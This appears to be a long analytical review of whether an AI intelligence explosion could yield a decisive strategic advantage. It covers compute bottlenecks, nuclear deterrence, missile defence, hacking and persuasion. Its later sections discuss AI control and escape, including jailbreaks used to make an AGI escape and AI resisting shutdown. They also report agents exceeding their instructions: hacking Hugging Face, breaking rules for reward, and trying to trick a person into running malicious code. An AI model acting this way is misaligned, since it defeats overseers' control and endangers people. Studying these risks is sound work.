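Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe ways to do AI research with less compute. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so automated researchers might learn to skip many large experiments. They could also find bugs before a run starts, stop a run once the result is clear, and analyse every result in more depth than people have time for. Some research needs little compute, such as work on prompts,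 fine-tuning and the software scaffold around a model. But such improvements may soon run out if nobody trains a new model, which is Ord's doubt about scaffolding.

From past trends alone, Eth and Davidson would put the return to software research at roughly 1 to 4, but they lower this to 0.5 to 2 when hardware is held constant. The return has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Even at 0.7, though, software would become about 30 times better in a little under a year if the first doubling after full automation took a month.

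Davidson's overall estimate, which he calls very tentative, is a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year, despite the bottleneck. So even though he argues against the bottleneck, he seems to think it could well prevent growth that fast.

### Algorithms that need bigger training runs

Chips could hold back progress even if experiments cost nothing, because some algorithms pay off only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work finding that the efficiency of pretraining, the long first stage of training, improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability is

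C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, C is 100. Improving the algorithms to 1,000 leaves C at 100, because there isn't enough compute to make use of them. An operator with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop improving, however brilliant its AI researchers were.

This may describe the past better than the future. Developers expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that would suit bigger training runs. If the number of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds. But Eth and Davidson suggest that each new scale may have offered a fresh set of easy discoveries, a supply that would end with fixed hardware. Neither side has tested its guess, because the number of chips has never stopped growing. Tadepalli's simulations leave out shortages of compute for both training and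 experiments, so the 49% that end in an explosion should fall if either shortage matters.

### Data

Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for AI that is already better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly got around this by letting models make many attempts and learn from those a computer confirms are correct. This method suits AI research well because an agent can change code, run it and see whether training got faster. It suits biology less well because the feedback comes from laboratory work, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

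Researchers disagree about how tightly data limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher's claim that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, and an earlier analysis suggesting that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data. If the researcher is right, rivals who copied the leader's algorithms without its data would gain little. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering the text used for pretraining gives a one-time boost. Tasks and feedback for later training look easier to expand, and AI could help design them.

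Deployment supplies another kind of data, which helps to drive the loop that Sytsma calls a development flywheel. This could widen a lead, because a rival can learn an algorithm from a paper or a new employee but can't get the leader's records of millions of customers that way. It also gives operators a reason not to keep their best models to themselves. An operator that did so to stop rivals from copying them would learn only from its own staff and agents.

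### Fast at AI research, slow at everything else

The same shortage of data is why AI might improve much faster at the narrow task of AI research than in its broad abilities. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition for broad abilities to accelerate as well:

r + (percentage change in pass-through for each 1% improvement in algorithms) > 1

The exponent for the narrow loop is r, and pass-through is how much a 1% improvement in algorithms raises broad ability. Suppose r is 1.2, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate, but each 1% improvement in algorithms cuts the pass-through by 0.3%. The sum of 1.2 and −0.3 is 0.9. Each time algorithms double, their growth rate rises by about 15% and the pass-through falls by about 19%, so the growth rate of broad ability falls by about 7%. Algorithms would improve faster and faster while the AI's skill at, say, logistics or diplomacy improved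 more and more slowly.

However, the division between narrow and broad abilities isn't clear. Many tasks that a computer can check have military uses, including some kinds of hacking.

"Growth spurts" limit leads in a similar way. In the earlier example, training needs two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If the leader has made that process 1,000 times as efficient and a rival only 10 times, the leader needs 50.05 units in total and the rival 55. A hundredfold lead in that process is therefore worth only about 10% overall. The lead would matter much more if the leader's AI then learned to improve the other process, which it would probably do before the rival's. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

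### Software, chip technology and chip production

A chip shortage lasts only until someone makes more chips, and AI could also speed up production. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the delays in each of the three loops and, very roughly, how far each could go before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Room for growth in effective compute |
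|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a new model, less for later adjustments | about a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Design and research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to fit new technology into factories, and many more to print the chips | about a million-fold |
| Chip production | Mining, building and running chip factories, with robots | Years to build a factory | about 100,000-fold using energy on Earth |

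The delays could shrink as AI improves. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimated that replacing the existing chips takes about a year at recent rates of production. An operator could get enough chips for its own largest training runs sooner.

The supply of chips is growing quickly in 2026, but Cunningham and colleagues think that power, capital or the size of the economy may limit further growth. Local opposition is already a constraint in the United States, where at least 20 data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over the last three years total $85 billion.

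For rivals, the difference between the delays matters more than the final limits. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which a software explosion slows after roughly a thousandfold improvement, and chip technology and production then expand much more slowly. During that stage, the leader would have to wait for hardware, while followers could keep working on their software. In another scenario, software improves so much that the leader can use its AI to shorten the hardware delays, and there is no noticeable slowdown. Nobody can say with confidence which scenario is more likely until someone measures s properly.

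### A head start or more chips?

A bottleneck slows every operator, but it can shrink a lead that comes from better AI without shrinking one that comes from more chips. Suppose two operators have the same number of chips and abundant AI labour, but the leader's AI does twice as much research per chip. If s is 2, the leader's research output approaches twice the follower's. If s is 1, it is about 1.4 times the follower's, and if s is below 1, it approaches the follower's, because both operators are waiting for experiments. Now suppose their AI is equally good but the leader has four times as many chips, and both divide their chips in the same way between running AI researchers and experiments. The leader then produces four times as much research whatever s is.

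This affects how a lead changes over time. The table shows how many times better the leader's AI is than the follower's in two invented cases. In both cases, the two operators have reached their ceilings, research output is proportional to chips, and λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5 as before. The units are chosen so that the follower's AI improves fourfold in the first year.

| Years from now | Leader has a one-year head start and the same chips | Leader has no head start but four times the chips |
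|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Long run | 1 | 7.0 |

The head start fades, but the advantage from having more chips lasts and settles at a factor of seven. The follower's lag in time keeps growing, however, because it needs 2.6 times as long as the leader to reach any given level. A severe bottleneck would therefore weaken the fear that being a few months late means losing forever, and strengthen the fear of a rival with far more hardware.

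If Davidson is right that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, the leader's better AI keeps its full value and this comforting result about head starts no longer holds. Who wins therefore depends partly on how the dispute over near-frontier experiments is resolved.

A leader can increase its share of the chips by reinvesting its revenue in more of them, as in Sytsma's model. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year, already do this, although outside investors still provide most of the money. Investors' beliefs about who will win therefore partly determine who gets the chips.

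Davidson and colleagues conclude that the owners of existing chips and the best algorithms would control a software explosion. Most of the world's AI compute and most leading developers are in the United States, so they expect the explosion to happen there, and perhaps inside one company if it is large enough. A government may be able to use more chips than any one company has, since it could combine those of several companies under its jurisdiction. Chinese developers don't obviously make up for their smaller share of compute by using it differently. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that they divide it between experiments and final training runs in about the same proportions as OpenAI.

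Control spreads as progress comes to depend on hardware. If progress requires better chips, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain leverage, because the leader can't continue without them. If progress requires many more chip factories, mines and power stations, Davidson and colleagues think China and the Gulf states could be heavily involved, because they can build industry quickly and have more permissive rules. An American operator might then lead throughout the software stage but lose ground during construction, unless its AI had already found a way to build factories much faster.

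## Does better AI become military dominance?

An operator with a large lead in AI research still has to turn that lead into power over its rivals. Better conventional weapons might be enough against a country without nuclear weapons. A nuclear power is a much harder target, because it can still destroy the winner's cities after losing every conventional battle.

### Three outcomes under one name

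Writers use "decisive strategic advantage" for at least three different outcomes. The most extreme is world domination. Bostrom defines the term as having enough power to achieve it, and Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, require the holder to get its way across all levers of power and be able to keep doing so indefinitely. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, requires only that the holder be able, and plausibly willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. He reasons that such an actor would eventually dominate the world.

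A lesser outcome is that the leader escapes a rival's deterrent. It could then attack that rival without suffering retaliation it would find unacceptable, though it might still be unable to govern the rival afterwards. Another lesser outcome is lasting economic superiority, the only one that Sytsma's model for RAND describes.

Large technological or economic leads have not always let a country impose its will on its rivals. According to Pimpale, from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said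 that the United States had unquestioned technological dominance in Vietnam and over the Taliban but lost both wars. They added that the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet neither country can make North Korea give way on anything its government cares about enough.

### Decades ahead in weapons

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that better AI would bring military dominance is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but he estimates in Situational Awareness that the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because AI would compress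 decades of weapons research into those years.

A lead of a few years in AI could become a lead of decades in technology if research ran about ten times as fast as it does now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow AI down. At that pace, a three-year lead would amount to 30 years of technology. The lags of four to seven months between open and closed models, or between Chinese and American ones, would amount to only about three to six years.

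The Gulf War is good evidence about conventional war, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would overcome nuclear arsenals too. Better sensors and analysis could locate the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could enter an enemy's country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

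According to Rendall and colleagues, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises the same threats to submarines, launchers and missiles. The paper calls the goal of such a project a "strategic monopoly" and argues that other superpowers would not accept a large disadvantage in AI. But it doesn't assume that RSI delivers a monopoly. In one of its scenarios, an American project keeps control of its self-improving AI but gets neither superintelligence nor a superweapon, and the balance of power shifts little.

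### Why nuclear weapons change the contest

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues against the idea that better AI becomes military dominance. He draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a country strike an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Before nuclear weapons, a country as poor as North Korea could not have held off a determined great power without a strong ally. Now, as long as enough of North Korea's warheads would survive an attack to retaliate, they protect it from invasion no matter how many more warheads, tanks and soldiers the United States has.

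Fearon compares a conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, where size, strength and skill decide the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. Better AI would make an operator's military stronger and more skilled, but this would help much less against a nuclear rival unless it destroyed the rival's ability to threaten nuclear war.

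For this reason, Patell and Guest say that a DSA requires bringing the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level. They think it is not at all clear that this will be possible. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried and thinks that AI could make it realistic by the mid-2030s. He still lists six things the attacker must manage at the same time:

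- stop the rival from launching its missiles as soon as it detects the attack;
- find and destroy its submarines;
- find and destroy its mobile launchers;
- destroy its missile silos;
- intercept the missiles that survive;
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Even a very high success rate against each target can still leave a large chance of missing at least one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and that the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 110 is 0.99^110, or about 33%.

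How much retaliation a country would accept is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think destroying 90% of Russia's arsenal would achieve little because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States, while the American government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The same AI could therefore give a decisive strategic advantage to a ruler who doesn't mind losing cities but not to a more cautious one. Pimpale thinks more precise missiles with much smaller warheads could also weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons, by cutting expected deaths in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands.

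### Finding the submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of most nuclear forces to destroy, and Winter-Levy says each could carry as many as 200 warheads. An attack that missed one could therefore fail. AI could help with every step of finding submarines, but no step involves only software.

| Step | What better software could speed up | What still needs hardware or time |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a submarine | Picking out a faint signal from sonar, magnetic and satellite data | Satellites and underwater sensors, some of them in hostile waters |
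| Keeping track of it | Steering underwater drones without human pilots | Building, powering and replacing the drones |
| Attacking all of them at once | Planning and timing the attack | Weapons within reach of every submarine |
| Knowing that the plan works | Simulating it | Full-scale trials against the real targets, which nobody can hold |

Navies mostly listen for submarines because seawater blocks radar, but only low-frequency sound travels far enough. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Pimpale suggests searching from orbit. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers could detect a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

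These sightings would be intermittent, so Pimpale thinks underwater drones would have to follow each submarine. The number of drones needed depends on how good the first sighting is. If submarines could be anywhere in 30 million square miles of ocean and each drone could watch 100 square miles, the attacker would need 300,000 drones on station. If satellites could tell the drones where to start, the attacker might need only a few for each submarine, plus enough spread around the oceans to arrive before the submarine was lost. Pimpale's plan is much cheaper than covering the whole ocean with sensors, but it depends on satellites that don't exist yet working well against an enemy trying to defeat them.

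A defender can make its submarines harder to find or attack by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines from decoys, or keeping its submarines close to home, as Russia and China generally do. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that they could also hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. That forecast would be less reassuring if AI allowed several decades of research to be done in those 20 years.

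The United States has held a temporary military advantage before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, its navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. According to Winter-Levy, the tracking was never good enough for a disarming first strike.

Finding mobile launchers probably depends more on software. Winter-Levy thinks the United States already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and better AI could search them without new sensors. Rivals might not notice this breakthrough, though they would almost certainly notice a new satellite constellation or a fleet of drones. But a defender can cheaply drape netting over roads, build dummy launchers and drive the real ones faster. A follower whose AI lags badly could do all of this, so a compounding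 lead in AI doesn't automatically become a compounding advantage over a rival's nuclear force.

Fearon adds that no amount of intelligence can produce information that nobody has collected. If a general picks a route by tossing a coin in private, an AI can't know the result before the order goes out. He also cites Edward Geist's argument that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally impossible. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would make that strong a claim. Even if the problem can't be solved in general, an attacker needs to solve it only for the particular forces it faces.

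### Two warheads out of 200

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike, but it would have to stop almost every surviving warhead. Suppose one submarine escapes and launches 200 warheads. A defence that stops 99% of them still lets two through on average. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, the chance that none gets through is 0.99^200, or about 13%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the defence could miss only about one warhead in 1,900.

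Real failures would probably not be independent. If a new kind of decoy fools one interceptor, it may fool them all. A defence with a 99% chance of stopping everything and a 1% chance of stopping nothing also lets two warheads through on average, so the average hides this risk. A government couldn't tell from a simulation whether its interceptors would fail independently or all at once.

Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%. That is a success against conventional weapons, but at that rate about three still got through, and three nuclear warheads would have been a catastrophe. Long-range missiles are also much harder to stop. They travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and the defence has less than 30 minutes to spot them, tell warheads from decoys and destroy the warheads.

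A first strike combined with a defence is stronger than either alone. If only five warheads survived, the same 99% defence would have a 95% chance of stopping them all. But warheads survive in groups, and a single missed submarine leaves up to 200.

Pimpale's case for a working defence depends on interceptors becoming cheaper than missiles. In his example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so an attacker can add missiles for much less than the defence must spend to stop them. This reverses if an interceptor costs $100,000. But that would be a hundredfold cut, and he expects AI to cut costs by about a factor of ten. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the attacker could also add decoys, which cost less than interceptors.

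Even the tenfold cut is hard to get from Pimpale's figures, which come from two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development account for 28–48% of their spending, and management, legal and sales costs for 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for free, the product would cost between a third and a half of what it does now. To make it ten times cheaper, manufacturing costs would also have to fall by about 70–80%. Pimpale thinks research and overhead also inflate the prices of many components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

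Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a missile defense system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even at a tenth of the price, it would cost $350 billion. A perfect missile shield also wouldn't stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a desperate government could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

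### Designs, factories and armies

Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, with three spent on design, four on testing and three on production. If AI made design ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the weapon would still take 7.3 years. Halving the testing and production times as well would cut the total to 3.8 years. These figures are invented, but they show why a rival might close a lead of a few months in AI before that lead produces any advantage in deployed weapons.

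Fearon gives reasons to expect the slow stages to stay slow. Even if AGI has a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people still have to set up factories and production lines, and the armed forces have to learn to use the drones. This involves thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests who don't share everything they know. The country that gains the most militarily may therefore be the one that reorganises its defence industry best, which Fearon thinks probably depends more on its society and government than on its AI. He also thinks new battlefield technology would tend to favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. But he allows that early users could seize limited territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones.

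People who expect an industrial explosion think AI would speed up production too, because robots would build factories that make more robots, and output would keep doubling without more human workers. Forethought's limit of roughly 100,000-fold growth in chip production is about 17 doublings away, so how soon production could reach it depends on how long each doubling takes.

Aschenbrenner imagines millions of missile interceptors. The table shows how long an operator would need to make its first million if it started at 1,000 a year and its output kept doubling.

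| Output doubles every | Time to a million interceptors |
|---|---|
| Year | 10 years |
| Three months | 3 years |
| Month | 14 months |

Aschenbrenner estimates that the whole economy would grow by tens of per cent a year. At 30%, it would double about every 2.6 years. One industry can grow much faster by taking workers, materials and energy from the others. But the example leaves out the time needed to invent the interceptor, build the first factory and put the interceptors where they are needed. Interceptors in low orbit, for instance, spend most of their time over the wrong part of the world.

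An operator that leads in AI might not lead in construction. Aschenbrenner notes that China added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. If robots need power, mines and building permits, an operator that is behind in AI could be ahead in the industrial stage.

An industrial explosion is the most plausible route to lasting economic superiority, and it would give the leader enormous advantages over countries without nuclear weapons. But Fearon's point about North Korea applies however rich the leader becomes, and a very rich operator would still have to worry about a much poorer rival's surviving warheads. Its wealth could buy influence over matters that the rival doesn't think are worth a nuclear risk.

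### Hacking

Cyber operations need little hardware beyond the computers that run the AI, so an operator with only a short lead could use them. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligences might use cyberattacks to shut down weaker militaries before anyone had widely deployed such AI systems.

There is already evidence that AI can carry out serious attacks. In an incident that METR investigated, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's investigation, published in August 2026, to show that AIs knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a nuclear early-warning system outright, but thinks that AI's growing ability to find software flaws could help to confuse or delay it.

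A technology company is a much easier target than a nuclear command network. The American network consists of more than 150 systems, and some command bunkers elsewhere are 700 metres underground. States can physically disconnect the most important parts from other networks, and Fearon expects them to do this more thoroughly as AI improves. Winter-Levy adds that an attacker would probably need continuous access, which the victim might discover and treat as the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also couldn't test the attack on the real network in advance.

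Disabling the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, designed to launch a retaliatory strike automatically if the leadership appeared to be dead. Hacking is therefore more useful for buying time while other weapons destroy the rival's forces, which still requires finding the submarines.

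Hacking could matter more in conventional war. If each side may have hacked the other, commanders can't be sure a complex operation will work, and Fearon thinks this could make them slightly less willing to start one. If only one side could remove every intrusion from its own systems and disable the other's communications, it would have a large advantage, at least briefly. Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic. AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

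### Persuasion

Persuasion could in principle get round nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on leaders who want to resist and officers who will carry out their orders. If an AI could change their minds, its operator could gain control of a country without destroying its nuclear submarines.

Fearon makes an exception to his argument for highly effective targeted mind control that one side develops and uses first. But he considers it fanciful that AGI could quickly persuade huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted. He says social media have so far mainly increased division and reduced trust, and he expects AI propaganda to do the same. This could weaken a rival, but a government with divided citizens isn't necessarily easier for a foreign power to control.

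There is some evidence that AI is already very persuasive. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. But getting a general to disobey an order to retaliate would be much harder than being more persuasive than an expert, partly because the general has colleagues and may know that a hostile AI is trying to influence him.

This finding is better evidence for gradual political influence than for sudden control. Winter-Levy says that states have a very mixed record, at best, of coercing nuclear powers with information campaigns, hacking or sanctions. But his examples come from campaigns run by people, so that record would be a poor guide if AI became much better at persuasion than any person.

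### Weapons nobody has thought of

Every estimate so far concerns weapons that people can already describe. Fearon objects to crediting AGI with every power that physics allows, because no policy could protect against every such threat. He adds that racing for such powers wouldn't even make sense, since nobody could trust their own government with them.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They give the example of viruses before modern medicine, and cite a comparison with gorillas speculating about how humans might defeat them. This is a reasonable objection to great confidence in deterrence, but it doesn't make any particular superweapon more likely, or show that the leader would get it before its rivals had adapted.

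Pimpale suggests that the first technologies early superintelligence reached would probably be ones people already expect within 20 to 50 years, and that an operator worried about competitors would use the first method that worked. He points out that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one, although he didn't know the mechanism. If this is right, satellites, drones and interceptors are the right technologies to study first. The reasoning becomes less useful the longer a leader keeps pulling ahead, because AI would eventually run out of weapons that people had already imagined.

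## What does obedience change?

Rulers who wanted a war have usually needed thousands of other people, some of whom could refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. An operator with an obedient AGI might need nobody else. The AGI would follow an order to hide, improve itself and attack to disarm a rival, leaving the operator's own reluctance as the only restraint.

Obedience also removes a reason for restraint that the AGI itself might have had. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI with its own goals has a reason not to build a better AI. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a more capable system will share its maker's goals, so any maker, human or artificial, risks creating a powerful competitor. An obedient AGI has no goals of its own to protect and would build the successor when told to. The operator then bears the risk that the successor won't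 be obedient.

### The least scrupulous operator

Herd thinks the biggest problem with a world of many human-controlled AGIs is that the worst operator tends to attack first, since better people hesitate longer. In a footnote to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he writes: "The only long-term prize goes to the most vicious."

The worst operator's character therefore matters more than the typical operator's. Suppose one in 20 of the people who might control an AGI would attack unprovoked. A group of 5 operators would then have a 23% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 50 would have a 92% chance.

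But an operator that moves first can still lose. If head starts compound, a ruthless operator whose AGI is a year behind would probably lose to the leader even with the advantage of surprise, so only the scruples of the few operators near the front would matter. If head starts shrink, many more operators could plausibly win, but starting first would be worth less. Herd assumes that everybody else holds their AGIs back, which allows for both many possible winners and a decisive first move. One operator who lets its AGI improve without limits could then overtake more cautious leaders. This is possible, but a cautious leader would presumably watch for it and could drop its own limits in response.

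### Two per cent a year

Suppose each operator has a 2% chance each year of ordering an all-out attack, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N operators does so in a given year is

1 − 0.98^N

which is about 10% for 5 operators and 64% for 50. Years and operators count equally in this formula, so 5 operators also reach 64% after ten years. The 2% is invented, like the 1% in the earlier example.

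Operators who watch one another would not decide independently. Suppose each operator's yearly chance of ordering an attack is 1% in nine years out of ten, and 11% in the one year in ten when there is an international crisis. The average is still 2%, but the yearly chance that at least one of 50 operators attacks falls from 64% to 46%, because the attacks cluster in crisis years. Clustering also makes it more likely that several operators attack in the same year. With 5 operators, the chance that two or more do so nearly triples, from 0.4% to 1.1%.

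Fear could instead raise the risk. In Herd's argument, people attack partly because they expect someone else to, so each operator's chance of attacking should rise with the number of operators. If that chance were 4% a year among 50 operators, the chance of at least one attack in a given year would be 87%.

The risk probably wouldn't stay constant over time either. It should be close to zero while an AGI is too weak to win, and rise as an attack becomes feasible. But each year without an attack is evidence that an operator isn't the kind of person who would attack. Suppose each operator has an 80% chance of being someone who would never attack and a 20% chance of being someone with a 10% chance of attacking each year. The average risk in the first year is again 2%. Over twenty years, 5 such operators have a 62% chance of producing at least one attack, compared with 87% if each operator's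 risk were 2% every year, because those who have held back for a decade are mostly people who never would attack. A change of leadership would undo much of that reassurance.

People other than an AGI's owners may also be able to give the order. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd assumes that skilled users can jailbreak every current language model, meaning they can get it to follow instructions its developer trained it to refuse. If AGI has the same weakness, any user could tell it to escape and put them in charge, and training that emphasises following instructions would make this easier. Training an AGI to refuse harmful requests might stop some of these users, but probably not an operator who controls the training.

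### Does the leader stay in control?

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) requires some person or group to stay in control of the most powerful systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this point in *Against racing to AGI* to question whether an intelligence explosion would give one country a DSA. The speed of an explosion makes a lead valuable, but it also makes the systems harder to control because people have less time to notice and correct mistakes.

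In their account, racing adds to the danger. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as AI's capability stays below the level that developers know how to handle. When tests show that capability is about to pass that level, the developer has to stop, and a racing developer is unlikely to do so. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI and use its help before a more capable one replaces it.

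People who favour racing reply that better AI speeds up safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical work. But they expect racing developers to put most of their AI labour into capability, and they point out that some of the risk is political. For example, however good the AI is, it would take time to negotiate an agreement that gives the loser of the race a reason not to start a preventive war.

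They summarise their case as a game between two states. The payoffs are invented and only their order matters.

| | Racing, as its advocates see it | Racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it | Holding back, on either view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Rival races | 2 | 1 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does. The revised payoffs support this only narrowly, because racing is still better if the rival races and equally good if the rival holds back. Their stronger argument is that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They also note, but set aside, the possibility that disasters such as human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. If two racing states each got a payoff of −1 instead of 1, holding back would be better against a rival that races.

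### Obedience from one generation to the next

Ord points out that RSI could let a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it. One failure might therefore be permanent, so even a small risk in each generation matters. If each generation has a 95% chance of producing an obedient successor, the AI has about a 60% chance of still being obedient after ten generations. With a 99% chance per generation, that rises to about 90%.

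According to a survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers would have to check their safety guarantees again for each successor, because the process that builds the next AI can itself change and might relax its criteria for accepting new versions. Existing proofs that an AI's goals survive self-modification apply to idealised agents, and experiments on how alignment changes have covered only short sequences of updates.

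Checking that each new generation of AI is obedient takes time, and compounding can make that delay a large disadvantage in a race. As an invented example, suppose a generation takes two months and doubles capability, and thorough checks add a month. In a year, a careless operator completes six generations and a careful one four, so their AIs become 64 and 16 times as capable as at the start. Suppose also that the checks raise the chance of an obedient successor from 95% to 99% per generation. The careless operator then ends the year with a fourfold lead and a 26% chance that nobody controls its AI, compared with a 4% chance for the careful operator.

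The generations may not be independent, because an obedient AGI could help check its successor. Herd considers this a major advantage of obedience, since an operator can tell the AGI to be honest about itself and help with alignment. By 2025, though, he had become less confident that obedience would be easy to build and more confident that developers would try to build it. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* explains several difficulties.

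An AGI rewarded in training for carrying out its latest instruction has a reason to resist anyone who would cancel or replace that instruction. Making it care most about the next instruction removes this reason but gives it a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't receive instructions while it is off. Herd suggests ranking its goals so that it first shuts down if told to, then stays open to new instructions, then carries out the latest one. He thinks this feels "uncomfortably like a clumsy hack", though current models already handle several ranked goals fairly well.

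Memory is another difficulty, because an AGI that thinks about what its goals mean and remembers its conclusions is in effect changing those goals. Developers already train models to predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and Herd expects it to be hard to predict how such a mixture of goals would develop.

The game theorist Vincent Conitzer, who also models the decision to start RSI, has broader doubts. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he describes an October event where his working group tried to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. The suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly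 online, and others an AI that builds factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow. A third possibility is an AI whose thinking nobody can follow.

Obedience would mean little in that last case. Conitzer compares it to asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey. An operator in the dog's position could still give orders but couldn't judge whether the AGI had carried them out as intended. He also doubts that handing alignment research to AI would solve the problem, because people would still have to build the AI that does the research, and he isn't confident they could do that last piece of alignment work well. He accepts that RSI might fizzle out, but objects that nobody has a clear way to predict which of these outcomes will occur.

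### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The evidence about real systems comes from agents well short of AGI. In August 2026, AISI found agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in its tests. These included trying to trick a person into running malicious code, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). The most serious case OpenAI has found among its own models is the attack on Hugging Face, which *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026) describes as a failure to contain agents being tested.

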